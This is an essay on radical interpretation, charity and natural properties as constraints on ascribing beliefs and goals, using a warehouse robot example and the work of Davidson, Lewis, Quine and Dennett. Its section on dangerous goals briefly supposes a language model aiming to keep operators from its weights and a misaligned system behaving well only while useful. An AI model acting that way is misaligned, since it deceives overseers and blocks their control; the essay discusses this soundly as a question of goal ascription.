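# Radical interpretation, charity and natural properties as constraints on ascribing goals

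## Why behaviour alone fits too many beliefs and goals

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a system believes, wants and means from facts that do not already mention beliefs, wants or meanings. Donald Davidson set out the project under that name in 1973, and David Lewis restated it in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). Lewis imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, down to the masses and charges of his particles, and asks how Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings follow from that. An interpretation assigns beliefs and desires to a system. Behaviour permits far too many interpretations, because for almost anything a person, an animal or a machine does, one can find an absurd belief and an absurd desire that together make the behaviour sensible.

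An agent's behaviour alone fits many pairs of beliefs and goals, including absurd ones. Davidson and Lewis proposed constraints to exclude the absurd pairs. One is charity, which requires interpreting the agent as largely rational and largely right. Lewis added a preference for beliefs and desires about natural properties, meaning properties whose instances objectively resemble one another. Philosophers disagree about whether these constraints suffice and whether they reflect anything beyond the habits of interpreters.

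### Credence, utility and a single choice

Belief and desire are attitudes to propositions, which are things that can be true or false. Someone can believe that it is raining, or want it to rain. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a numerical counterpart for each. Credence is degree of belief, represented by a probability, so someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks there is a one-in-four chance of rain. Utility is a number for how strongly an agent desires an outcome. It has no absolute scale, so Lewis fixes its zero and unit arbitrarily, much as one does with temperature. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the action would lead to that outcome. On this account, a rational agent takes an action with the highest expected utility.

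Take a warehouse robot that carries parcels from a conveyor belt to a loading bay. It stands at a junction with a parcel for a waiting truck. Pallets sometimes block the short corridor. If the corridor is clear, the parcel arrives on time (utility 10); if not, the truck leaves without it (utility 0). The long corridor is always open, but the truck has to wait (utility 6). Suppose the robot has credence 0.7 that the short corridor is clear. Then the expected utilities are:

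- short corridor: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
- long corridor: 1 × 6 = 6

So the robot should take the short corridor. Suppose an observer sees it do so and tries to work backwards to the numbers. A credence of 0.7 and a utility of 6 for the late parcel would explain the choice, but so would a credence of 0.4 and a utility of 3, which describe a robot that is less confident about the corridor and dislikes delay more. With the other two utilities held at 10 and 0, the choice shows only that ten times the credence is at least as large as the utility of the late parcel, which is one inequality in two unknowns. Further choices add inequalities and narrow the numbers down if the observer already knows which outcomes the robot cares about, but the problem is much worse if the observer doesn't.

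### A utility function for any behaviour

Let h* be the complete history that the robot produces, including every turn of the wheels and every movement of the gripper. Let U be a utility function with U(h*) = 1 and U(h) = 0 for every other history h. No history scores higher than h*, so the robot's behaviour maximises U. The argument uses no facts specific to the robot, so it works equally well for a person, a chess program or a falling stone.

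The construction also works under uncertainty. The robot cannot know in advance which corridors will be clear, so it cannot know which history it will produce. But we can assign utility 1 to every history in which the robot always moves as it is disposed to move in the circumstances, and 0 to all others. Following its dispositions then has an expected utility of exactly 1, whatever the robot's credences, and no course of action can do better. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, AI Impacts notes that any history of behaviour is therefore consistent with coherence, in response to arguments that advanced systems will become coherent in the sense of acting like maximisers of expected utility.

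A simpler trick gives every outcome the same utility, which makes every action optimal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) traces this observation to work from 1998 and 2000 on inferring rewards from behaviour, which found that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) adds that modelling something as an agent with a constant utility function makes no false predictions, but no substantive ones either. Unlike a constant utility function, the function built from h* rules out everything except what the robot does. It is still uninformative, because nobody can write it down without first knowing what the robot does.

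### Four interpretations of the parcel robot

Suppose that the robot has worked for some years. When a pallet blocks its way it goes round, and when it drops a parcel it picks the parcel up again. A canal runs behind the warehouse, and no parcel has ever ended up in it. Here are four interpretations:

- (a) The robot wants parcels at the loading bay.
- (b) The robot wants parcels at the loading bay before 2030 and in the canal afterwards.
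- (c) The robot wants to make exactly the movements that it makes.
- (d) The robot wants parcels in the canal, and believes that the loading bay is the canal.

Each of them makes every trip so far rational. Almost everyone would accept (a) and reject the others, but the reasons for rejecting them differ, and a constraint that rules out one may not rule out another.

Interpretation (c) is the function built from h* put into words, and it is empty. If someone leaves a pallet across the usual corridor tomorrow, we can use (a) to predict a detour that ends at the bay, but we can use (c) to predict only that the robot will do whatever it does. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, makes the same point with the lectern in a lecture room, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. We already knew that the lectern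 would stay put, and we chose the belief and the desire to match. Abel and colleagues give similar cases: a broken thermostat with the "goal" of setting the room to 20 degrees, which is the only thing it can do, and a rock with the "goal" of rolling downhill.

Dennett argues that a physicist who could compute the path of every particle would still miss something objective, even though she could predict the robot, or us, without mentioning goals. This is his reply to the worry that predictive use is a parochial standard. There are indefinitely many ways to order shares, with different finger movements and different voices, and all of them have much the same effect on the market. Likewise, countless different paths end with a parcel at the bay, and (a) picks out what they have in common, while (c) only lists them.

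Another way to rule out (c) is to require that utilities attach to outcomes and not to the movements that lead to them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes an agent's final goals this way, by its utility function over outcomes. If an outcome is just where the parcels end up, two histories that leave them in the same places must have the same utility, which rules out the function built from h*. This restriction seems sensible, but the interpreter has to assume it, because the behaviour doesn't establish it and some agents, such as dancers, do care about their movements. It also doesn't rule out (b) or (d), which are both about where parcels end up.

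Interpretation (b) implies a splash in 2030, so it is not empty. Its fault is that the content of the desire combines two unlike cases. The standard example of such gerrymandered content is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before 2030. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same observations thus fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two generalisations differ in what they imply about emeralds not examined before 2030. Nobody expects blue emeralds, but the observations alone do not explain why we are right not to.

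Goodman argued that whether "green" or "grue" needs a date in its definition depends on the words one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue if someone examines them before 2030 and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before 2030, and otherwise bleen". The same move works for the robot. Let "stowed" mean at the bay before 2030 and in the canal afterwards, and let "sunk" mean in the canal before 2030 and at the bay afterwards. In this vocabulary (b) becomes "the robot wants parcels stowed", and (a) becomes the more complicated "the robot wants parcels stowed before 2030 and sunk afterwards". To say that (a) is the simpler interpretation, one needs some reason to prefer our vocabulary. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, looks for that reason in the properties themselves.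 His example of a gerrymandered desire is the desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

Interpretation (b) is still possible. Dennett allows for bizarre desires, but holds that ascribing one requires a special story, such as that a saboteur wrote the date into the robot's software. Without such a story, we have no reason to prefer (b) to (a), or to any of the thousands of similar interpretations with other dates and other bodies of water.

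The contents in (d) are ordinary. "In the canal" is no more gerrymandered than "at the bay", and confusing two places is a common mistake. (d) also predicts the same detour round the pallet as (a). The problem is that the belief doesn't fit the robot's evidence. The robot has cameras and a map, and it has visited the bay thousands of times without meeting any water. Dennett's working rule is to ascribe belief in the truths that a system's experience has made available and that bear on its interests. A false belief needs a history that explains it, such as a lie from a trusted friend or a trick of the light, and this robot has no such history that would lead it to mistake a concrete platform for a canal. The error must also exactly cancel the effect of the odd desire on the robot's behaviour. Lewis argues that, for any reasonable interpretation of any agent, there is another with offsetting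 errors of this kind.

### Finding out a goal and having one

So far, "fits" has meant only that an interpretation agrees with the trips the robot has made. From here on, we use Lewis's more demanding standard, by which an interpretation fits when its credences and utilities make the system's behaviour rational after every possible course of evidence, including evidence the system never receives. An engineer can therefore test (b) before 2030 by setting the robot's clock to 2031 and watching where it goes. If the robot still goes to the bay, (b) fails as it stands.

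We can rescue (b) by supposing that the robot remains certain, whatever its clock shows, that 2030 has not yet come. Similarly, (d) needs a belief about the bay that seeing water could never change, and (c) has to become a desire to make whatever movement the robot would make in the circumstances it is in. The repaired interpretations are more absurd than the originals, but no experiment on the robot's behaviour can distinguish them from (a).

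The clock test separates two problems. Before the test, the robot's dispositions distinguished (a) from the original (b), but our evidence did not. This is underdetermination by evidence, where there is a fact but we do not yet have enough data to know it. After the repairs, there is no further behaviour to observe. If nothing else favours (a), there is no fact about which interpretation is correct. Philosophers call this indeterminacy.

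Lewis uses the all-knowing interpreter of Karl to dramatise the question "how do the facts determine these facts?", that is, how the physical facts determine what Karl believes and wants. For Lewis, Karl's beliefs and desires are indeterminate where the physical facts don't settle them. Chalmers similarly distinguishes a theory of what a system's states mean from a theory of what makes them mean it. For example, explaining that "+" means addition because of how a community uses the sign goes further than reporting that it means addition. Interpretationism is a theory of what makes states mean what they do. It holds that having a belief or desire consists in the fact that the correct interpretation assigns it. For an interpretationist, what someone believes and wants therefore depends on what makes an interpretation correct.

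Philosophers in this tradition differ over how much indeterminacy to accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* takes the work of Davidson and his predecessor W. V. Quine to show that there can never be one correct way of determining what someone means and believes. Dennett accepts that there is sometimes no fact of the matter, for instance about people who deceive themselves, but thinks the possibility of radically different and equally good interpretations of a human being has little practical importance. Lewis thinks that fit alone would leave indeterminacy everywhere, so he looks for further constraints.

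Looking inside the machine helps more with the first problem than with the second. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of an agent's behaviour with probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activity. The probes recovered the agent's own position and the location of its goal. A similar probe in the parcel robot might well find a stored location that guides its steering, which would be evidence against (c). But it would not settle the dispute between (a) and (d), which is over whether the stored location represents the bay or represents the canal with the wrong coordinates. Lewis had already given Karl's interpreter all the physical facts, including those about Karl's internal workings.

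### Claims about dangerous goals

To learn what an AI system is aiming at, safety researchers need to distinguish its goals from its beliefs. As Chalmers points out, it matters a great deal whether a system believes that a war has broken out or has a war as its goal. Interpretations such as (d) undermine this distinction because they change the goal and adjust the beliefs to compensate.

Suppose an auditor reports that a language model has the goal of keeping its operators away from its weights. If any goal fits the model's behaviour given suitable beliefs, then this one does, and so does the goal of helping the operators, combined with strange beliefs about what helps them. We would then learn nothing about the model from the report that we could not also say of a thermostat. A finding that a model has only harmless goals would be just as uninformative, since we could make it about any model.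 The familiar warning that a system with misaligned goals might behave well for as long as that serves its purposes also makes sense only if something beyond its good behaviour so far determines what its goals are.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because there is no general way to tell a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. Its example is a mouse that runs through a maze towards cheese. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. These examples don't support so strong a conclusion, because one can swap the cheese or delay the meal and see what the mouse does, just as one can reset the robot's clock. They are cases of underdetermination, and the conclusion requires rival goals that no such test could tell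 apart.

The repaired form of interpretation (d) is a case of that kind, and here the argument of Abel and colleagues has more force. They hold that one can describe every system with outputs as if it pursued a goal, so some additional principle has to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones. Lewis would agree with that much. But Abel and colleagues also call the choice of principle arbitrary, which makes a system's having a goal relative to a frame of reference that the observer picks. That does not follow from the need for a principle. If some principle were part of what having a belief or a desire is, the choice would not be arbitrary, and an interpreter who ignored that principle would be wrong about the robot.

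## Davidson's principle of charity

Davidson proposed charity as a principle of this kind. To interpret others charitably is to find them largely rational and right by one's own standards. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, a collection of his later essays, calls this the only policy available to anyone who wants to understand other people. He holds that a creature we could not interpret in this way would have no thoughts. The view grew out of a problem about translation.

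### Quine's radical translation

In 1960 Davidson's teacher Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist translates this as "Lo, a rabbit". Once she has worked out which words signal yes and no, she can test this guess by asking "Gavagai?" in front of other rabbits and in front of an owl. Quine thought that speakers' dispositions to assent and dissent were the only facts that could make a translation correct.

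As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Quine's argument, the evidence for translating "gavagai" as "Lo, a rabbit" also supports "Lo, an undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the expression she takes for "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so a yes would fit both translations. Quine concluded that there is no fact about what "gavagai" refers to.

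In practice the linguist will translate the word as "rabbit" and continue the conversation. Quine later described her practice using Neil Wilson's phrase "the principle of charity". On this principle, if a translation has the speakers constantly asserting silly things, the translation is more likely to be at fault than the speakers. Quine considered this practical advice that could not show one translation to be correct and its rivals wrong.

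### Solving for belief and meaning together

Davidson gave the principle a larger role. Gross's *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics* describes his project as starting by asking what someone would need to know to understand another person's speech, and what evidence could support that knowledge without already presupposing it. Davidson's answer to the first question was a theory that states, for every sentence of the language, the conditions under which it is true. For example, the theory might state that "Es regnet" is true in Karl's language if and only if it is raining. Because a language has indefinitely many sentences, the theory has to derive these statements from a finite stock of axioms about words, a method Davidson adapted from the logician Alfred Tarski.

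Davidson allowed the interpreter to use as evidence which sentences Karl holds true, and when. She can know this without knowing what the sentences mean. But Karl holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes. Suppose he calls emeralds "blue". He may mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them. The interpreter could work out his meanings if she knew his beliefs, or his beliefs if she knew his meanings, but she starts with neither.

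Davidson's solution in 1973 was to hold belief steady while solving for meaning:

1. Observe which sentences Karl holds true and in what circumstances. He holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him, and seldom otherwise.
2. Assume that most of what he holds true is true. "Es regnet" is then probably true when it is raining.
3. Build a theory of truth for his language. Patterns of inference reveal words such as "and" and "not". The interpreter then divides sentences into names and predicates, and writes axioms for each.
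4. Revise. Where the theory makes Karl wrong, decide whether he has made an intelligible mistake or an axiom needs changing.

The last step matters because a theory can pair one sentence with the wrong condition and still happen to say something true. "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true and grass is green, so it is correct to say that the sentence is true if and only if grass is green. But "Schnee" appears in many other sentences, which Karl uses when there is snow around. An axiom that connects the word with grass will soon imply that he is wrong nearly all the time.

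### Coherence and correspondence

Davidson later divided charity into two parts, coherence and correspondence (*One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Argumenta, 2017). Coherence requires the interpreter to find the agent's thought largely consistent. Correspondence requires her to see the agent as responding to the same features of the world that she would in the same circumstances, and so as mostly right about them.

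Making each of a person's beliefs true can conflict with making sense of what he thinks and does. Davidson once walked into his neighbour's house believing that it was his own. When he found the neighbour's wife there, he thought it exceptionally kind of her to offer him a drink in his own house. He supposed that his wife had rearranged the furniture, as she sometimes did, and bought some new pieces. He realised his mistake only when he noticed that the whole room was a mirror image of his living room. An interpreter who tried to make each of his beliefs true would have struggled to understand him. If she lets him be wrong about whose house it is, nearly everything else he thought and did makes sense.

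### Adding desire

Davidson's 1973 procedure largely leaves out desire and treats belief as all or nothing. His 1980 essay "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" adds both desire and degrees of belief. The interpreter now starts from an agent's preferences for one sentence being true rather than another, which the interpreter can again know without understanding the sentences. Davidson derives the agent's desires, degrees of belief and meanings from these preferences, using Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory.

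In Jeffrey's theory the desirability of a sentence measures how welcome its truth would be, given what the agent already expects. A tautology, such as "tomorrow it will snow or it won't", is no news to anyone, so we can set its desirability at 0. Now take any sentence s. The tautology "s or not s" can be true in two ways, and its desirability is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

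prob(s) × des(s) + prob(not s) × des(not s) = 0

Suppose that s has desirability 2 and its negation has desirability −1. If p is the probability of s, then 2p − (1 − p) = 0, so p = 1/3. If the negation had desirability −4 instead, p would be 2/3. We can therefore infer the agent's credence in a sentence by comparing how much she would welcome its being true with how much she would mind its being false. Davidson says that he might want equally to find a quarter in the street tomorrow and to have no nuclear war tomorrow. But he would hardly mind missing the quarter, and he would mind the war enormously, so he must be nearly certain that there will be no war.

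To use the equation, the interpreter has to recognise negations and tautologies in a language she doesn't yet understand, and the equation itself helps her do this. An average of two positive numbers cannot be 0, so no rational agent prefers both a sentence and its negation to a tautology. Davidson shows that if the agent's preferences among sentences containing a connective always fit the pattern this rule predicts for "not both", and the agent is not indifferent to everything, then the connective means "not both". Logicians can define "not", "and" and "or" from that one connective. Once the interpreter knows the agent's probabilities, she watches what changes them. A sentence to which Karl gives a probability near 1 in a downpour, and a lower one when he can barely see the weather, probably means that it is raining. His conditional probabilities show what he counts as evidence for what,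 which helps her interpret more theoretical words.

The preferences still don't uniquely determine the probabilities and desirabilities. If we multiply the probability of every sentence by 1 + des/10 and divide its desirability by the same factor, the agent's preferences stay the same, provided that every desirability was above −10. In the example, s would then have probability 0.4 and desirability 5/3, while its negation would have probability 0.6 and desirability −10/9. The answer of 1/3 therefore depends on the choice of scale for desirability. Davidson welcomes this, since he expects a similar indeterminacy in the interpretation of language.

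Both calculations assume that the agent's preferences form a rational pattern. Without one, there would be no probabilities or desirabilities for the interpreter to find. Davidson compares this to measuring length, which makes sense only if "longer than" is transitive, meaning that if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C.

### Charity as a condition of having thoughts

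Davidson thinks a belief gets its content partly from its relations to other attitudes. The belief that it is about to rain, for example, tends to make someone who wants to stay dry take an umbrella, and it fits badly with the belief that the sky will stay clear. A belief that lacked enough of these relations would not be about rain. An agent's attitudes must therefore be largely coherent to have any particular content.

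A belief's content also depends on its causes. Davidson argues that, in the plainest cases, the best we can do is take a belief to be about whatever regularly causes it. If rain regularly causes Karl to hold a sentence true, then in holding it true he believes that it is raining, and he is usually right. He could not be wrong about nearly everything in his surroundings, because if his beliefs had different causes, they would have different contents. Something similar applies to desires and values, so the interpreter must also find that Karl wants many of the things she wants.

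These two claims might show only how we ascribe attitudes. To conclude that charity is a condition of having them, Davidson needs a further premise connecting what agents think with what interpreters can find out. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, quotes him as holding that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about what a speaker means and believes. If this premise is true, anything with thoughts must be largely rational and largely right by the interpreter's own standards, since she has no others to apply.

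### Being right and being reasonable

Richard Grandy objected in 1973 that an interpreter who maximises true beliefs will sometimes choose the wrong interpretation. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man at the party with a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul cannot see him. An interpreter who wants Paul to be right will take him to mean the man in the garden, even though Paul has no idea that this man exists. We understand the remark much better if we ascribe to Paul a false belief that anyone in his position might have formed about the man in front of him.

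Grandy's alternative was the principle of humanity, which requires the interpreter to ascribe attitudes, including mistaken ones, that would be reasonable for someone with the agent's life and evidence. Lewis adopted a version of it, and Davidson moved some way towards it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Davidson's mature principle as one of maximising intelligibility, which sometimes means ascribing a false belief. His view about causes also gives the right answer in the party example, because the man with the glass of water prompted Paul's remark. After these concessions, the number of true beliefs no longer matters. But the interpreter must still agree with the speaker about plain matters, such as that there is a man over there with a glass, for the mistake to make sense.

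### Agents who reason badly

People hold inconsistent beliefs, deceive themselves and act against their own better judgement. Davidson replies that all such irrationality departs from the agent's own standards, so an agent must have standards to be irrational. He imagines someone choosing among a large house at $1,000 a month, a medium one at $800 and a small one at $600. She prefers the large house to the medium one and the medium to the small, because the extra cost is modest each time. But she prefers the small house to the large one, because $400 more is too much. These preferences are inconsistent by the standards of decision theory. When Davidson objects, she answers that those are his standards, not hers.

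Davidson thinks he would be mistaken to ask her to agree to these standards. She already has them, since she would have no definite preferences about houses unless most of her attitudes conformed to them. Some of her attitudes can still violate them. She can even believe something and also believe its negation, as long as she doesn't put the two together, but she cannot knowingly believe an outright contradiction.

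This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a single lapse refutes charity, but it is less convincing as an account of how much coherence an agent needs. Davidson admits that there is no definite list of basic principles, and says that the more basic a norm is, the less it is an empirical question whether someone conforms to it. His only empirical claim is that experiments on decision theory seldom find perfect consistency but also find few absurd departures from it. The argument therefore gives us reason to think that no agent is completely incoherent, but it does not settle which credences an interpreter should ascribe to someone who handles probabilities badly.

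### Minds very unlike ours

The requirement that thoughts be open to human interpretation seems parochial. Davidson doesn't think a thinker has to be made of any particular material, and he would not change his mind about Daniel Dennett's mental powers if Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips. But he holds that an artefact thinks only if a human interpreter could understand it. To be understood, it would need a body that responds to many of the things our bodies respond to, and a suitable history of dealings with those things. According to Argumenta, Davidson also argues that a complete failure of translation would leave us no reason to suppose that a creature had a language, while a partial failure presupposes that we have understood a good deal.

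The argument seems to move from the claim that we have no reason to believe they have thoughts to the claim that they have none. Byrne counts the apparent possibility of believers whom no human could interpret as a potential refutation of Davidson's view. He also gives a more ordinary case, in which you are walking alone in a forest and glimpse a motionless rabbit. You think "Lo, a rabbit", give no sign of having seen it, and forget it before the walk is over. You certainly had the belief, because you would have mentioned the rabbit if you had met a hunter a moment later, but someone who watched everything you did would not find it.

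One can meet both objections by dropping the human observer and keeping the constraints. The correct interpretation is then the one that best satisfies charity given everything the agent would do, whether or not anybody could discover it. Lewis does roughly this, and Byrne says that his objections don't count against the view that dispositions to behave fix mental states. But dropping the observer creates a problem for Davidson, because charity means interpreting agents as right and rational by the interpreter's standards, and without an interpreter we need to know whose standards apply.

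### Temperature scales

More than one interpretation may satisfy the principle of charity. We can take "Rome" to refer to Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to cities in Italy. Or we can take "Rome" to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and the predicate to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. The second interpretation is strange, but it makes "Rome is a city in Italy" true in exactly the same circumstances. This didn't trouble Davidson. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he compared such alternatives to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. He took the same view of the emeralds, where one interpretation changes what "blue" means and the other changes the belief. The pattern in the speaker's behaviour is real, and different theories can describe it equally well. Quine had inferred that there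 are no facts about meaning, but Davidson thought this was no more warranted than inferring that there are no temperatures.

Hilary Putnam used reassignments like that of "Rome" to argue that charity does not make reference any more determinate. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) he showed how to reinterpret "a cat is on a mat" so that, in the actual world, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, without changing the sentence's truth value in any possible world. One can do the same for a whole language. Charity is a preference for interpretations that make the right sentences true, and both interpretations make the same sentences true, so charity gives no reason to prefer either. If we add that a word must refer to what causes its use, Putnam replies that the word "causes" needs interpreting too.

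Davidson can accept the result for individual words, because he thinks a word's reference matters only through its contribution to whole sentences. The same reply works for beliefs and desires if we identify them by the circumstances in which they would be true or satisfied, since the reassignment doesn't change those circumstances. But it doesn't cover rival interpretations that do change them. A desire for parcels at the loading bay and a desire for parcels in the canal after 2030 are satisfied in different circumstances, so they are different desires rather than one desire measured on two scales.

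Kirk Ludwig, replying to commentators on his work with Ernest Lepore, argues that the comparison with temperature fails more generally, and that radical interpretation is therefore impossible. Karl tends to hold "Es regnet" true when it is raining, but his doing so also correlates with many other conditions along the causal chain, such as patterns of light reaching his eyes. To the interpreter these are different states of affairs, so theories built on them give the sentence different meanings. If Karl's behaviour fits two such theories, she must conclude that she doesn't know which is correct.

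Different temperature scales are harmless because numbers have more structure than temperatures do. Zero is a special number, for instance, but it doesn't have to mark a special temperature on either scale. Interpretation would work the same way only if the interpreter's language drew distinctions that the speaker's language lacks. But Ludwig points out that the speaker may use the interpreter's own language, in which case both draw the same distinctions.

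Piers Rawling, one of the commentators, adds that rival theories may disagree even about which of Karl's inner states are beliefs, so that it is unclear which beliefs charity is supposed to make true. Ludwig suggests that each acceptable theory should make true most of the beliefs it ascribes. That makes the principle usable, but it leaves Karl without a single set of beliefs that all the theories describe.

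In a 1994 reply, which Byrne cites, Davidson denied ever arguing that every language must be open to radical interpretation. He said he had argued only that such interpretation is possible. This weaker position protects him from some counterexamples, though not from Ludwig's objection that the evidence never suffices. It also weakens the premise that what agents think is always open to an interpreter, and without that premise charity may be merely how we understand each other. Ludwig would keep the view that language is public and add the assumption that the speakers we interpret are psychologically like us.

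### Triangulation

Davidson came to rely on something like this assumption himself. In "What Thought Requires" (2001) he asks why a belief we would describe as being about a lion is not about the light streaming from the lion, or the nerves it stimulates, since these cause the belief too. His answer brings in a second creature. Two individuals see a lion, and each hides behind a tree in sight of the other. Each can connect the lion with the other's reaction. They do not have nerves or incoming light in common, so the nearest cause they share is the lion. Davidson calls this triangulation. It also makes room for error. If one of them, in poor light, reacts to the lion as he usually reacts to a gazelle, he can check his reaction against the other's behaviour.

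Byrne objects that if an actual companion is required, then there is no fact about what I use the word "chair" for if nobody ever overhears me say it. One could reply that a companion would have taken me to mean chairs, but then a merely possible companion is enough, and Davidson's argument for a real one fails. The idea about common causes might survive this objection. Davidson claims only that triangulation is necessary for thought, and adds that a creature also needs a network of related concepts.

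Triangulation requires both creatures to find the same things similar. Each must group this lion with earlier lions, and the other's present reaction with the other's past ones. According to Davidson, our concepts are what make a creature's responses to lions similar to one another. We find the lions alike and the responses alike, and only a creature that sorts things much as we do would notice either similarity.

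### Charity and the parcel robot

Davidson would not attribute beliefs or desires to the parcel robot, because it has no language and no idea of being mistaken. We can still ask how his constraints would sort the interpretations if the robot had beliefs and desires.

Charity counts heavily against (d), on which the robot wants parcels in the canal and mistakes the loading bay for the canal. This supposed belief is false about something obvious, and unlike Davidson's mistake about the house, it makes nothing else easier to understand. The point about causes is a stronger objection. If the bay regularly produces the internal state that guides the steering, then that state represents the bay, and it was wrong to call it a belief about the canal. If the robot's desire sends it to what it correctly represents as the bay, then it wants parcels at the bay, which is interpretation (a).

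It is harder to exclude (b), on which the robot wants parcels at the bay before 2030 and in the canal afterwards. These preferences are consistent, and they satisfy Jeffrey's equation as well as ours do. Charity counts against the repair that saved (b) from the clock test, because that repair gives the robot a belief about the date that no clock can change. But we can instead suppose that the robot expects the place at the end of the corridor to be the bay until 2030 and the canal afterwards, looking exactly the same throughout. It will then drive there whatever its clock shows. Before 2030, everything it believes about what it has observed is true, and its credences can obey all the laws of probability. We think the expectation unreasonable because the place has been the bay every day so far, but every day so far also fits the hypothesis that the place is the bay before 2030 and the canal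 afterwards.

Which desire charity favours depends on what the interpreter herself wants. We don't want parcels in the canal after 2030, so (a) makes the robot more like us. But an interpreter who grew up with the word "stowed", and who wants her own parcels stowed, would find (b) more familiar. Triangulation has the same limitation. Two observers agree that the robot is responding to the bay because they both group the bay of 2029 with the bay of 2031, and two creatures who sorted things more strangely could agree just as firmly on a stranger cause. To reject (b) for a better reason than that we don't happen to think that way, we would need some things to be more alike than others, regardless of who is sorting them.

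## Lewis's principles of fit and humanity

Lewis came to think that some things are more alike than others regardless of who sorts them, and that what we believe and want partly depends on this. But this idea is a small part of his theory, which is mostly about how beliefs and desires work together to produce behaviour, and what it would be reasonable for someone to believe and want.

### Solving for Karl

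Lewis's 1974 problem starts from P, the whole truth about Karl as a physical system, including his history and how he would have moved if the forces on him had been different. The task is to work out from P his beliefs and desires as we would express them, the same beliefs and desires as he would express them, and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis assumes that two physically identical Karls could not differ in any of these.

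Davidson gave his interpreter much less information: only which sentences Karl holds true, or would prefer to be true, and in what circumstances. Lewis treated Davidson's problem as part of his own, because someone who knows which sentences Karl holds true already has Karl's beliefs in Karl's own words and only needs to translate them. He suspected that this part has no determinate solution by itself, since it neglects what Karl's other behaviour shows about his beliefs. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour, and then to derive the meanings of Karl's words from his beliefs and desires about talking to other people. On this approach, a creature without a language can still have beliefs.

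Lewis takes his constraints from common sense. We share a tacit theory of how people work, which philosophers call folk psychology, and Lewis holds that "belief" and "desire" get their meanings from their places in that theory. Karl might turn out to have no beliefs, but any beliefs he has must more or less conform to it. So for Lewis, the standards built into our concepts of belief and desire apply even when there is no interpreter. Some object that these standards are only our opinions about what is reasonable. Lewis replies that the alternative is to use opinions we don't hold.

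### Rationalisation and Charity

Lewis lists six constraints, four of which concern Karl's language. The other two, Rationalisation and Charity, fix his beliefs and desires.

Rationalisation requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. The interpreter lists the things Karl could do at a given time, and the one he does must have the highest expected utility, or tie for it. Lewis counts only raw behaviour, such as the path of Karl's fingers. Signing a cheque does not count, because it requires certain intentions, which the interpreter has yet to discover.

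Charity requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to, by our lights. A crude version would give him our own beliefs and desires. Lewis's improved version allows for differences in experience, and it has two parts:

- There is a single inductive method, meaning a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to roughly his.
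- There is a single system of basic values, meaning things wanted for their own sake, that would yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs and roughly Karl's when combined with his.

Suppose Karl has eaten mushrooms twice and fallen ill both times. He believes that mushrooms are poisonous and wants none in his soup. We disagree with him on both points, but we would probably have formed the same belief on the same evidence, and with that belief we wouldn't have wanted mushrooms in our soup either. Lewis says "roughly" because upbringing also affects methods and values. For example, Karl may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisation or to like raw eel.

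If no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly, several compromises may be equally good. Lewis accepts this kind of indeterminacy, for example about the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refuses to accept that two interpretations that ascribe different beliefs or desires could both satisfy all the constraints perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. This makes his theory hard to refute with examples of perverse interpretations, since he can treat each one as a reason to add another constraint.

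### The definition of fit

In 1983 Lewis gave a more exact account in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. An interpretation consists of two functions on these worlds. The function C gives each world a probability. It represents the agent's dispositions to form beliefs, so we can think of it as the agent's credences before any evidence. The function V gives each world a number for how desirable it is according to the agent's basic values.

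Let E be a proposition that specifies a stream of sensory evidence. To condition C on E, we discard the worlds where E is false and scale up the probabilities of the others until they add up to 1. For any world w where E is true,

C(w | E) = C(w) / C(E).

The desirability of a behaviour B after evidence E is then the average value of the worlds where both B and E are true, weighted by their probabilities:

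des(B, given E) = the sum, over all worlds w, of C(w | E and B) × V(w).

Lewis's two definitions are:

- C and V *rationalise* behaviour B after evidence E if and only if B is at least as desirable, given E, as every alternative.
- C and V *fit* an agent if and only if, for every possible stream of evidence E, receiving E would put the agent into a state that would cause behaviour that C and V rationalise after E.

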